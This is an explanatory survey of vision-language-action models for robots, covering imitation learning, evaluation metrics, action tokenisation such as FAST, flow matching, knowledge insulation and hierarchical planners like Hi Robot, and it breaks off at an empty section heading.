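# Vision-language-action models for robots: architecture, training data and what successive versions can do

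## What a vision-language-action model is and how it is tested

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs commands for a robot's motors. Google coined the name in July 2023 for its RT-2 model. According to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026), both the name and the approach soon became industry standards in the United States and China. Developers now show VLA-controlled robots folding laundry, making espresso and tidying homes that were not in the training data. They tend to claim that a new version is more dexterous or copes with more unfamiliar situations, and these two claims need separate tests.

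A vision-language-action model (VLA) controlling a robot arm might be given the instruction "put the cup in the sink". A few times a second, the model receives the newest camera frames, the current position of every joint and the instruction, and returns a short run of future commands for the arm and gripper. Roboticists call this run, often about a second's worth of commands, an action chunk. The arm carries out some or all of the chunk at tens of commands a second, and the cycle repeats until the cup is in the sink or somebody stops the attempt. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, writes this as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability the model assigns to each possible chunk Aₜ given the observation oₜ, which consists of the images, the instruction and the joint state at time t. A policy is anything that maps a robot's observations to its actions, so a VLA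 is one kind of policy.

Researchers define VLAs slightly differently. For Kadam and Parsa, a VLA starts from a pretrained vision-language model (VLM), a network that has already learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. The VLM becomes the VLA's backbone, the large part that processes images and words. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, require the system to take in images and language and generate the control commands itself, but it need not contain a VLM. Their definition excludes models that only choose among ready-made skills. RT-1, the predecessor of RT-2, had no VLM, so it counts as a VLA only under the second definition. The two definitions seldom conflict over later models, because starting from a VLM has become standard. Kadam and Parsa also leave out Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a general model from October 2026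 that controls robot arms by writing and running code.

### From separate programs to one network

The older way to get the cup into the sink is to use several programs in sequence. One finds the cup in the image and estimates its position in three dimensions, another plans a path for the arm that avoids the tap, and a controller turns the path into motor currents. Engineers can test, repair or replace each program on its own. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) argues that this kind of engineering, combined with learned parts, is still the approach most likely to get robots into commercial use in the next few years. (Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist, co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines work that way.) The drawbacks are that engineers have to foresee the situations the robot will meet, and that the path planner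 relies on the vision program's estimate even when it is wrong.

Early attempts to bring language models into robotics still used a chain of models. Google's PaLM-E, from March 2023, produced instructions in English, such as "move the blue block to the left", which a smaller model on the robot turned into movement. According to Lee, the RT-2 team removed the smaller model and trained the large one to output the movement.

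Networks that turn images directly into arm movements existed before VLAs. RT-1, with 35 million parameters, learned from about 130,000 recordings of real robots. ACT, a method for cheap two-armed robots, learned fine manipulation skills from just 50 demonstrations. Without a VLM, however, such a policy must learn most of what it connects with the word "cup" from robot recordings. If no operator picked up a blue enamel mug in those recordings, little else in the training links that mug to the word.

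### Imitation and compounding error

VLAs learn to move mainly by imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation) while the robot records its camera images and joint positions. Each recording is called a demonstration. Training then adjusts the network until, given the images from one moment of a demonstration, it outputs an action close to the one the operator took next.

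Demonstrations cover only the situations that a competent operator gets into. Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left and the cup tips. No demonstration shows a tipping cup, so the next command is more likely to be wrong too, and the frame after that may look even less like the demonstrations. Roboticists call this compounding error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. If a policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps, because there are T chances to make a first mistake and each can spoil up to T later steps. With ε at one in a thousand and T at 100, the bound is 10 mistakes per attempt, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors did no lasting damage.

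That result suits choices from a fixed list. Motor commands are continuous quantities, and for those Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved something worse: even where the physics damps out disturbances, a smooth, deterministic imitator can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Some habits of modern robot learning escape the proof. In a simulation of one such hard case, a policy that sampled its actions from a diffusion model strayed less than plain imitation, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight helped further. (The system was deliberately awkward. Sending no command at all eventually did better than every learned policy.)

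The usual argument for executing actions in chunks is that a robot that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to go wrong. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tests this argument. An older remedy, from Ross and colleagues, is to run the learned policy, ask the expert for the right action in the situations it reached, add those examples to the training set and train again. Physical Intelligence, a startup co-founded by five former Google roboticists, uses a version in which a person takes over when the robot goes wrong. Its researchers Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) also point out in *π∗0.6* that a policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations.

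### Why robot data are scarce

Robot demonstrations are slow to collect. RT-1's roughly 130,000 demonstrations took 13 robots and 17 months, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026). The RT-1 recordings used to train a later model, *UniWAM* (2026), total about 340 hours. Open X-Embodiment pools recordings from 21 institutions and 22 kinds of robot. The portion used in *OpenWAM* (2026) contains 1.3 million episodes but only about 1,911 hours of recordings. People put text and pictures on the web for their own reasons, whereas robot data require machines, operators and designed tasks, as *HumanScale* (2026) stresses.

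Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large VLM, while the largest teleoperated robot dataset reported by August 2025 held roughly one year of recordings. The comparison is loose because it traces back to a social-media post and an hour of reading is hardly the same unit as an hour of robot motion. Some developers also report more robot data. Kadam and Parsa list one model with about 20,000 hours, or a little over two years, but that still leaves a gap of tens of thousands to one. Ambi's machines have logged 22 years of data, but it comes from handling parcels, so volume alone does not close the gap.

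Robot recordings are also harder to combine than text. Each robot has its own embodiment, meaning its arms, hands, cameras and controls, so a joint command that works on one robot may be useless on another.

Starting from a VLM is appealing because its web training data already cover mugs, sinks and what people mean by "the blue one", so the scarce robot data can be used to teach movement. However, ordinary web data contain almost no motor commands or contact forces, and knowledge of mugs may not carry over to movement. He and Xu cite studies in which training on actions weakened the abilities that made the VLM worth using.

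### Generalisation and dexterity

A policy generalises when it succeeds outside its training data. A task, object or place is "seen" if the training data included it and "unseen" otherwise. An attempt is "zero-shot" if the model had no training data for that task, or for that pairing of robot and task. Outsiders often cannot check these labels. Of the 43 manipulation works that Kadam and Parsa tabulate, only 16 give any count of robot episodes.

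*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies changes to a task by whether they alter the image, the instruction, or the movement a competent robot would have to make. One change can alter all three. The paper also lists 22 finer kinds of change, but a coarser division into six is enough to interpret most test results.

| What is new | Example, starting from "put the cup in the sink" |
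|---|---|
| Appearance | A red cup in place of a white one, or dimmer light |
| Wording | "Pop the mug in the basin", or the same order in Spanish |
| Motion | The cup lies on its side, so the grasp has to change |
| Task | "Rinse the cup", with no rinsing in the training data |
| Place | A kitchen that appears in no recording |
| Robot body | Another arm or hand, with no demonstrations of this task on it |

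A new kitchen usually changes both what a robot sees and how it must move, so a result from an unseen home covers several rows of the table at once. Gao and colleagues instead changed one thing at a time, in 885 trials of three openly available VLAs at a replica of a sink from a public dataset. Models that scored well on one visual change tended to score well on others, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the correlation between changes of different categories was 0.02. Although correlations from three models are unreliable, a robot's performance with unfamiliar colours is clearly a poor basis for predicting how it will handle unfamiliar instructions.

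Dexterity is the ability to do work that is precise, depends on contact between surfaces, or needs two hands together, such as folding a dress or tightening the cap of a water bottle. Goldberg writes that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Dexterity is separate from generalisation. A robot that pushes the same plug into the same socket all day is dexterous but need not generalise, while one that can pick up almost anything in an unfamiliar kitchen and drop it into a bin generalises well with little dexterity. A developer's report that a new model folds shirts better on the table where it trained is therefore evidence only about dexterity.

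### Success rate, task progress and throughput

Most papers report a success rate, the share of attempts that the robot completes. An attempt in which the robot slips at the last step counts the same as one in which it never moves. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) calls success rate the dominant metric and recommends also reporting other metrics, statistics and a description of how the robot fails.

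Task progress gives partial credit for attempts that complete only some of a task. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that lets outside teams run their models on its robots over the internet and awards points by stage. Opening a drawer earns two points for reaching it, three for turning the gripper to the handle, four for pulling it open and one for moving the arm back. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) gives each attempt i a score qᵢ between 0 and 1. Progress is the average of the qᵢ, and the success rate is the share of attempts with qᵢ = 1. In the drawer task, by contrast, a robot can succeed with nine points out of ten because moving the arm back is optional. Rubrics vary, so progress scores from different laboratories are not comparable.

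Throughput is the number of successes per hour, as Amin and colleagues count it, and so it takes in speed as well as reliability.

A hypothetical trial shows how much results on these measures can differ. Two models each try ten times to put a cup in the sink, earning a quarter of the credit for each of four stages: grasping the cup, lifting it, carrying it over the sink and setting it down inside. Model A is slow and succeeds eight times, failing to grasp the cup in the other two attempts. Model B is quick and succeeds six times. In its other four attempts, it completes three stages but then drops the cup from above the sink.

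| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 60% |
| Task progress | 80% | 90% |
| Time for ten attempts | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Throughput | 16 per hour | 36 per hour |

Model A has the higher success rate, but Model B does better on both other measures. If Model B needed five minutes per attempt, its throughput would fall to about seven an hour and it would lead only on progress. Which model is better depends on what the cups are made of. At the speeds in the table, Model B drops 24 cups an hour, which is tolerable if they are plastic but expensive if they are china. Ten attempts per model is also a very small sample. Even if both models had a true success rate of 70 per cent, their results would differ by two or more successes in about 46 per cent of such trials by chance.

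### Where the evidence comes from

Controlled training experiments come closest to showing causes. Researchers train the same model with and without one ingredient, such as web images, and test both. Even this evidence is weaker than it looks. In a survey of 185 papers, He and Xu graded one claim about transfer from each. In 145 papers, the comparison isolated the factor that supposedly helped, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied, and the survey found no independent replications.

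Developers' own robot trials cover the newest models and the hardest tasks, but the developer chooses the tasks, the objects and often the person who resets the table between attempts. That person can affect the results. When Yakefu and colleagues let a model's developers reset the table, the developers found the positions in which the robot was most likely to succeed and kept using them.

Simulated tests let anyone rerun a scene with one thing moved, but they only approximate contact physics. Independent comparisons on real robots avoid that problem, and someone other than the developer resets the scene. They are most independent when the tester does not know which model is running. Records from robots at work provide information that a short trial can hardly measure, such as how often a person has to step in over weeks of use. Goldberg reports that Ambi's sorting machines run by themselves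 but drop a package a few times an hour.

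## How a model turns images and words into motor commands

The language model inside a VLA accepts only tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, and the model represents each one as a long list of numbers. The first stage of a VLA converts images and joint angles into lists of the same kind.

*OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced an open model with 7 billion parameters, describes the usual way to convert images for a language model. A visual encoder, a network pretrained on pictures, splits the image into small squares called patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A small network called a projector then converts each list into an image token, which has the same form as the tokens the language model uses for words. OpenVLA splits a 224-by-224-pixel camera image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Three cameras would produce 768 image tokens, compared with fewer than ten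 tokens for "put the cup in the sink". Some models pass the robot's joint angles through a separate projector, while others write them out as text.

The backbone processes the whole sequence in a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list of numbers with information from other tokens, weighted by how well they match it. After many layers, one token's list can combine information about the word "cup", the image patches that show a cup and the current angle of the wrist.

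*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes two ways the last stage can produce motor commands. In the discrete route, the backbone predicts commands as tokens, just as it predicts words. In the continuous route, a dedicated output network produces them as ordinary numbers.

### One token per joint value

RT-2 uses the simplest method of representing motor commands as discrete tokens. For each number in a command, the developer divides the range found in the training data into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin to a token, usually one that rarely occurs in text. If the gripper's sideways position varies over 10 cm, each bin is 10 cm ÷ 256, or about 0.4 mm, wide. A model that picks the right bin and outputs its midpoint is off by at most 0.2 mm. This requires no new training method, because the network learns to predict the right bin the same way it learned to predict the next word, by raising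 the probability of the correct token. A single training run can therefore include both robot demonstrations and captioned web images.

The method works poorly on fast robots with many joints. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, describe a two-armed shirt-folding robot that needs 14 values 50 times a second. One second of movement takes 14 × 50 = 700 tokens, which the model generates one at a time, each with its own pass through the backbone. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that OpenVLA takes about 0.24 seconds to generate the seven tokens for one time step. At that rate, 700 tokens would take about 24 seconds.

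Commands issued at a high rate also make poor training data. Suppose a hand crosses its 10 cm range at 5 cm a second. It moves about 26 bins between commands at five commands a second, but fewer than three at 50. At the higher rate, repeating the previous token is almost right, so a network can reach a low training error without learning where the hand is going.

Pertsch and colleagues isolated this effect in a toy problem. They trained a small network to draw a smooth curve through four given points, with the curve divided into between 25 and 800 steps. The curves were no harder when the steps were finer, but the error rose steeply until the network just repeated its first value for the whole curve. On real robots, policies trained with bins made no progress at clearing a table at 20 commands a second or folding T-shirts at 50 commands a second.

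### Compressing the chunk with FAST

The remedy that Pertsch and colleagues propose, a tokeniser called FAST, compresses each action chunk before the backbone learns from it. It relies on the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress pictures. The transform rewrites a series of values as a sum of cosine waves. Slow waves capture the overall sweep of a movement and fast waves capture sudden jerks. For one joint with values a₀ to a₍H−1₎ over a chunk of H steps, the weight of wave k is, apart from a constant factor,

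Cₖ = Σₜ aₜ · cos(πk(t + ½) / H).

Most robot movements are smooth, so a few slow waves carry nearly all the information. FAST first rescales the values of each joint so that most of them lie between −1 and 1, then applies the transform, multiplies the weights by ten and rounds them to whole numbers. For example, if a joint moves steadily through −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the four rounded weights are 0, −4, 0 and 0, using the usual constant factors. Reversing the calculation gives about −0.26, −0.11, 0.11 and 0.26, which differ slightly from the original values because of the rounding. A larger multiplier would preserve more detail but leave fewer zeros.

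FAST lists the slowest waves of all the joints first, then the next slowest, and so on. It then compresses the list with byte-pair encoding, a text-processing method that replaces frequent combinations with single tokens and so shortens long runs of zeros. A second of shirt folding shrinks from 700 tokens to 53, while a second of movement by a one-armed robot receiving five commands a second shrinks only from 35 to 20. Across the datasets that Pertsch and colleagues tested, FAST needed roughly 30 tokens per arm per second, whatever the command rate. Without byte-pair encoding, policies did worse on both tasks tested, though still better than with bins. Putting the slow waves first also helped, because the model then predicts the general shape of a movement before its details.

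Later tokenisers replace the fixed cosine waves with a code that a neural network learns from recorded actions. *ActionPiece* (2026) reviews four of these and adds its own. Developers often judge such codes by how closely they rebuild the original movement, but this can mislead. *Beyond Reconstruction Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several codes under matched conditions. A neural autoencoder lowered the rebuilding error further but did not produce the best policy, and its movements were more sensitive to a wrong token. The comparison used a single random seed, so it shows that rebuilding error and policy performance can diverge, but not how often.

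### Why averaging two good movements fails

Suppose a kettle stands between the cup and the sink. Starting from the same view, half the operators in the demonstrations carried the cup to the left of the kettle and half to the right. Regression, the simplest way to produce continuous output, returns one set of numbers, and training usually minimises the squared distance between those numbers and the demonstrations. If the left-hand path is −1 and the right-hand path is +1, an output x has an average squared error of ½(x − 1)² + ½(x + 1)² = x² + 1. This error is smallest at x = 0, which takes the cup straight into the kettle.

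Minimising the absolute error instead (L1 regression) favours the median. If 60 per cent of the operators went right, the best output is +1, a path that works. If exactly half went right, every value between −1 and +1 scores the same, so the training does not steer the network away from the kettle.

Models that output tokens one at a time avoid the problem. They can give the left-hand and right-hand bins each a probability of one half and draw one at random. The next token depends on the one already drawn, so the rest of the movement can stay on the same side.

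### Flow matching and the action expert

Flow matching gives a continuous output the same freedom. During training, the computer takes a recorded chunk a, draws random noise ε of the same size and picks a number τ between 0 and 1. It mixes the two into a noised action, τa + (1 − τ)ε, which is pure noise at τ = 0 and the recorded chunk at τ = 1. The network receives this mixture together with τ and the observation, and learns to output the direction from the noise to the action, a − ε. (The paper on π0, Physical Intelligence's first VLA, prints the direction as ε − a. Its rule for generating actions adds the network's output at each step, which works only with a − ε.)

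To act, the robot's computer starts from fresh noise and takes a few short steps in the direction that the network gives. In π0, as Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe it, there are ten steps:

new chunk = old chunk + 0.1 × (network output).

The training error here is again a squared distance, so the network still averages, but it now averages directions, and the average depends on how far the noise has already moved. For a single value x, an ideal network outputs (m − x)/(1 − τ), where m is the mean of the recorded actions that could have produced x, each weighted by the probability that it did.

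In the kettle example, suppose the noise starts at 0.5. At τ = 0, the starting value carries no information about the recorded action, so m is 0 and the value moves towards the middle, reaching about 0.35 after four steps. By then, a positive value is more likely to have come from a right-hand demonstration, so m starts to increase, reaching 0.91 at τ = 0.6. The value then rises to 1.0 on the tenth step. Noise that starts at −0.5 ends at −1. In a real model, the commands in the chunk go through these steps together, so the whole movement can settle on one side of the kettle.

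Ten passes through a 3-billion-parameter backbone would be slow, so Black and colleagues attach a smaller, 300-million-parameter network called the action expert. The backbone, a VLM called PaliGemma, processes the images and the instruction once and stores the results, and only the expert runs ten times. Each of the 50 commands in the chunk has its own token in the expert, and these tokens attend to one another and to the backbone's tokens.

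On a consumer graphics card, π0 takes about 100 milliseconds to generate a one-second chunk of actions. Pertsch and colleagues also built π0-FAST, which has no action expert and generates FAST tokens with the full language model. It takes about 750 milliseconds to generate a chunk of the same length.

However, when Pertsch and colleagues trained both versions on the same large mixture of robot data, π0-FAST matched π0 with a fifth of the computing time. In a separate test on unfamiliar tabletops, π0-FAST also followed instructions more closely than π0, which often ignored them.

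### Knowledge insulation

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes π0's slow learning and poor instruction following to how its two networks are trained together. Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which indicates how a small change in that weight would change the error. Gradients from π0's action expert flow back through the attention layers and alter the VLM backbone. The expert starts with random weights, so its early gradients are a poor guide to how the backbone should change, and they can damage what it learned from the web.

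Driess and colleagues train the backbone to predict FAST tokens while the action expert learns the same movements by flow matching. The expert can use everything the backbone computes, but a stop-gradient operation prevents the expert's error from changing the backbone, so the backbone learns about movement only through the tokens. The same training run includes web images with questions and captions. The token and flow-matching versions of an action cannot attend to each other, because the model could otherwise copy one from the other. When the robot acts, the action expert produces the commands quickly, without needing the FAST output.

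When models trained on many robots were tested on clearing a table, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach a similar level. The insulated model learned as quickly as π0-FAST. Each of its training steps takes about 20 per cent more computation because it learns two outputs, but it learns fast enough to need less computation overall than π0.

The evidence on instruction following is less consistent. When asked to put named household items into a drawer, in rooms absent from the training data, π0 often went for the wrong object, as did a version that learned both outputs but did not block the gradients. In the table-clearing test, however, a version without the gradient block also followed instructions well if its training included web data. Blocking the gradients and continuing to train on web data are therefore two ways to protect the backbone. Driess and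 colleagues concede that the insulated model still ignores some instructions, probably because objects and tasks appear together too predictably in the robot data.

Freezing the backbone and training only the expert, the most obvious way to protect the backbone, scored zero. VLMs learn from pictures and text, and their frozen features apparently lack information that a robot needs. Training the backbone with plain bins worked better than using flow matching alone, but worse than training it with FAST tokens.

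All these tests come from Physical Intelligence, the method's developer, and the advantage was clearer in some than in others. On tabletop tasks with DROID, a public dataset of one-armed robot recordings, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each ±0.09. The company has nevertheless kept the method. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a 2026 model that combines a 4-billion-parameter backbone, an 860-million-parameter action expert, FAST tokens and blocked gradients.

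### Changing only the output method

Several groups have kept most of a model fixed and changed only how it outputs actions. They did this mostly in simulation, where a model can attempt thousands of tasks.

Kim and colleagues started from OpenVLA, which uses bins, and tested it on LIBERO, a benchmark with four sets of ten tasks for a simulated arm. The original model succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time. The researchers gave the model empty placeholders for eight future time steps and had it predict all 56 values in one pass. Success rose to 90.2 per cent with the same 256 bins, and the model produced 26 times as many commands per second. Replacing the bins with continuous numbers raised success to 95.3 per cent with L1 regression and 95.4 per cent with diffusion, an older method that, like flow matching, turns noise into actions.

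Each score comes from 2,000 attempts, so chance in the test alone gives a standard error of about half a percentage point. The two continuous methods, regression and diffusion, are therefore indistinguishable, but the five-point gap between them and the bins is too large to be test noise. A second training run might still have come out differently. With 50 steps, diffusion took 1.9 seconds per chunk, compared with 0.07 for regression. Cutting diffusion to five steps lowered its score on the longest tasks by about one point, but with a single step it never succeeded.

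*VLANeXt Family* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 500 experiments, mainly on LIBERO and on LIBERO-plus, which tests models on changes in camera, lighting, wording or layout that they were not trained on. *What Matters in Building Vision-Language-Action Models for Generalist Robots* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) used CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that gives a robot five instructions in a row and counts how many it completes before it fails.

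| Study and test | Bins | Regression | Diffusion | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, LIBERO | 90.2% | 95.3% | 95.4% | not tested |
| Wu and colleagues, LIBERO-plus, one of four task sets | 43.4% | 48.4% | 48.3% | 45.0% |
| Li and colleagues, CALVIN, familiar scene, PaliGemma backbone | 0.44 of 5 | 4.04 of 5 | not tested | 4.09 of 5 |

Bins do worst in all three studies, but the size of the loss varies. In the first two, it is about five points or less. In the third, a robot using bins can hardly complete one instruction. That collapse depends on the backbone, because with one called Flamingo, Li and colleagues found similar scores of 1.22 for bins and 1.30 for continuous outputs. None of these comparisons included FAST, so they are evidence against bins but don't show whether other kinds of token would do as well as continuous outputs.

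The continuous methods' scores are much closer together than you would expect from the kettle example. Wu and colleagues found that regression did better than flow matching in a weak early model, but flow matching did better once they had improved the rest of the model. Removing flow matching from five finished models lowered their LIBERO scores by between 1.0 and 4.4 points. Li and colleagues found that in an unfamiliar scene, robots completed an average of 0.11 more instructions out of five with flow matching than with regression. The gain was far larger, 1.23 instructions, when they let the robot carry out each chunk in full instead of only its first command.

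One explanation is that demonstrations seldom include two equally good movements. *MARS Policy* (2026) argues that the choice matters only at certain moments of a task, such as when an arm can pass an obstacle on either side. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) questions whether flow-based policies learn several distinct movements on popular benchmarks, including some designed to test this. If they do not, these benchmarks are a weak test of flow matching's main theoretical advantage. Data from hundreds of operators with different habits would test it better.

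Li and colleagues also tested the action expert separately from flow matching. Giving the actions their own weights raised the flow-matching score from 3.68 to 3.84 instructions in an unfamiliar scene, but lowered it from 4.10 to 3.84 in a familiar one. They suggest that separate weights preserve more of the VLM's general knowledge, whereas shared weights let the model fit the scenes in its training data more closely. This agrees with Driess and colleagues' account of the backbone, although the differences are small and the tables include no measure of variation between runs.

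### Writing actions as plain text

Nvidia's *VLA-0* (Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues, 2025) is the hardest result to reconcile with the case against tokens. It uses an ordinary 3-billion-parameter VLM unchanged, with no bins, new tokens or action expert. The researchers prompt the model to write the next few commands as whole numbers separated by spaces, usually on a scale from 0 to 1,000. During training, they hide random characters of the correct answer so that the model has to rely on the image and cannot just continue a sequence of digits.

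VLA-0 scored 94.7 per cent on LIBERO, the best result Goyal and colleagues list for a model without large-scale training on robot data. In the same group, a Physical Intelligence model trained with knowledge insulation scored 93.3 per cent and Kim and colleagues' regression model scored 91.9 per cent. With robot pretraining and extra inputs, the regression model reached 97.1 per cent, ahead of VLA-0. On a cheap real arm, VLA-0 beat SmolVLA, a small model pretrained on data from that type of arm, by 12.5 percentage points across four tasks.

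VLA-0 also helps explain why the original OpenVLA scored only 76.5 per cent. VLA-0 scored 93.2 per cent with a scale of 250 steps, slightly coarser than OpenVLA's 256 bins, so bin width can hardly account for OpenVLA's lower score. OpenVLA also predicted one time step at a time from one camera, while VLA-0 predicts chunks from two. Wu and colleagues found that adding a second, wrist-mounted camera raised their score on LIBERO-plus from 56.2 to 80.5 per cent, a far larger change than any in their comparison of output methods.

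VLA-0 predicts each command several times, at successive time steps, and uses the mean. Without this averaging, its success rate on LIBERO fell to 92.0 per cent. Averaging should do harm if the predictions often disagree about which side of an obstacle to take, so its benefit here is another sign that LIBERO's tasks seldom involve that choice. In CALVIN's unfamiliar scene, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that a model completed 3.14 instructions on average when it averaged overlapping predictions, compared with 3.68 when it carried out whole chunks.

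The method is slow. On a high-end consumer graphics card, VLA-0 made four predictions a second, and the real-robot trials omitted averaging because it would have required running eight copies of the model at once. Goyal and colleagues also leave open whether plain text would keep its advantage after training on a large robot dataset.

### Where the comparisons disagree

Kim and colleagues rank their regression model above π0 on four tasks with a real two-armed robot. Driess and colleagues retrained a version of the regression model on their own data and found that it performed worst overall among the models they compared on table clearing. In both studies, the testers' own method won, and the losing method was tested under changed conditions. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on small new datasets, and Driess and colleagues left out part of the regression recipe.

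That missing part is FiLM, which uses the instruction to rescale the features that the visual encoder extracts. Kim and colleagues found it essential on the two-armed robot. Without it, their model reached for the right object in only 33 per cent of attempts, no better than choosing at random among three. Driess and colleagues left FiLM out and still report that the regression model followed instructions well. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues had as few as 45 demonstrations for one of these tasks, and in a set that small, the images alone can seem to predict what the robot should do.

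Studies disagree more sharply over backbones. Li and colleagues compared eight VLMs and found that PaliGemma, which π0 uses, was one of the two best by a clear margin. Wu and colleagues found it the worst of four, with 18.9 per cent on LIBERO-plus compared with 53.7 for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and 64.8 for a 4-billion-parameter one. *VLM4VLA* (2026) criticises the earlier comparison because its implementations were not consistent across backbones. Wu and colleagues, who used a large output network, suspect that a small one can hide the strengths of a better VLM.

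Tests on real robots have not settled which backbone is best. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compares three backbones with the same overall design. Gemma 4 did well on structured tasks, but PaliGemma2, a successor to PaliGemma, was the only one that ever folded a shirt. Larger backbones were not consistently better.

A backbone's training can affect a VLA's performance even when the backbone's size and design stay the same. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports gains of 7.6 to 21.4 percentage points from training a VLM further before turning it into a VLA. Every comparison used the same output network, robot data and fine-tuning budget. That range is wider than the gap between bins and continuous outputs on LIBERO, so a comparison of two output methods means little unless both models start from the same backbone weights.

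## Planning, memory and reaction time

The models described so far compute each action chunk from the newest camera frames, the joint angles and the instruction, and keep nothing from earlier chunks. That is enough to put a cup in the sink, but a ten-minute kitchen clean takes about 600 one-second chunks, or 30,000 commands at 50 a second. The newest frames often lack information the robot needs. For example, a closed cupboard looks the same whether or not the plates are inside. The instruction "clean the kitchen" does not specify the next movement, and a pan can slide while the model is still computing. Developers have responded by adding slower models that choose the next step, a memory of earlier events, predicted video, and ways to keep the arm moving during the computation.

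### A slow model chooses and a fast one moves

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two networks that both start from PaliGemma. The upper one, an ordinary VLM, takes the camera images and the user's request, for example for a vegetarian sandwich without pickles, and outputs a short command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The lower one, π0, receives that command instead of the request and produces the movement. The upper model runs again every second, or immediately if the user speaks, so an objection like "that's not trash" can change the command while the gripper is still holding a bowl.

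Teleoperated demonstrations do not come with complicated requests, so Shi and colleagues generated the requests synthetically. They cut the demonstrations into labelled skills of one to three seconds and prompted a large VLM to generate what a user might have said just before each one. For "pick up KitKat", the request might be "Can you get me something sweet?"

The researchers tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries. Each method had 20 trials per task, scored by someone who did not know which method was running. Hi Robot's instruction accuracy, the share of commands that suited both the request and the scene, was over 40 per cent higher than when GPT-4o chose the commands. The difference partly reflects fine-tuning, because GPT-4o had not been trained on the robot data.

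Comparing Hi Robot with a single network is a better test of whether two levels help. π0 alone, trained on the same generated requests, often cleared the whole table when the user wanted only the yellowish things removed. The scorer had to infer π0's intentions from its movements because it outputs no written commands, but π0 also made less progress on the tasks than Hi Robot. When a human expert replaced the upper model and supplied the commands, π0 carried them out almost flawlessly. Most of Hi Robot's remaining failures therefore came from the upper model choosing the wrong step.

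Other developers connect the two levels differently. In *GR00T N1* (2025), an open model for humanoid robots, NVIDIA calls the VLM System 2 and the action network System 1, terms that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised for deliberate and automatic thinking. NVIDIA trains them as one model, so they resemble π0's backbone and action expert more than Hi Robot's two separate networks. In February 2025, the robot maker Figure announced Helix, which has a similar division. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a looser arrangement in which a Google model calls a VLA as a tool, as a chatbot calls a search engine.

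| System | Slow part | What it passes on | Fast part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi Robot | 3-billion-parameter VLM, about once a second | A short command in English | π0 |
| GR00T N1 | 1.34-billion-parameter VLM | Internal features | Diffusion network with about 0.9 billion parameters |
| Helix | 7-billion-parameter VLM, 7 to 9 times a second | A single list of numbers | 80-million-parameter network, 200 commands a second |
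| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | VLM based on Gemini 3.5 Flash | Tool calls | Any VLA or robot program the developer connects |

A command in English is easy to check, and a developer can replace the lower model without retraining the upper one. However, English is a poor way to convey exactly where on a rim to grip. A list of numbers can convey such details, but only to a network that has learned to use it. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) point out in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* that designs with a very small fast part limit the size of the network that produces the movement.

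A powerful general model could in principle do both jobs, but it is slow. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8 per cent on the robot benchmark RoboLab-120 but took 18.56 seconds per inference, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet Huxiu. A robot running at 50 commands a second would need 928 commands to cover that time.

Gemini Robotics ER 2 is meant to be fast enough to plan the next step while the VLA carries out the current one. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and only text as output. The model therefore depends on other software for all movement, and one of its main jobs is to judge when that software has finished. Given a video frame and five equal bands of task progress, it picked the right band 57.4 per cent of the time. It did better at finding the moment of an event, such as when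 to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds, which is long enough to matter when a cup is nearly full.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 coordinated tools better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, whether the tool was a real VLA, a simulated one or a person steering the robot. Having a person steer the robot removes most of the VLA's motor errors from the test, just as using a human expert in the Hi Robot trials removed the planner's errors. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 VLA can also do its own planning by writing out its reasoning before it moves.

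### Text notes and past frames

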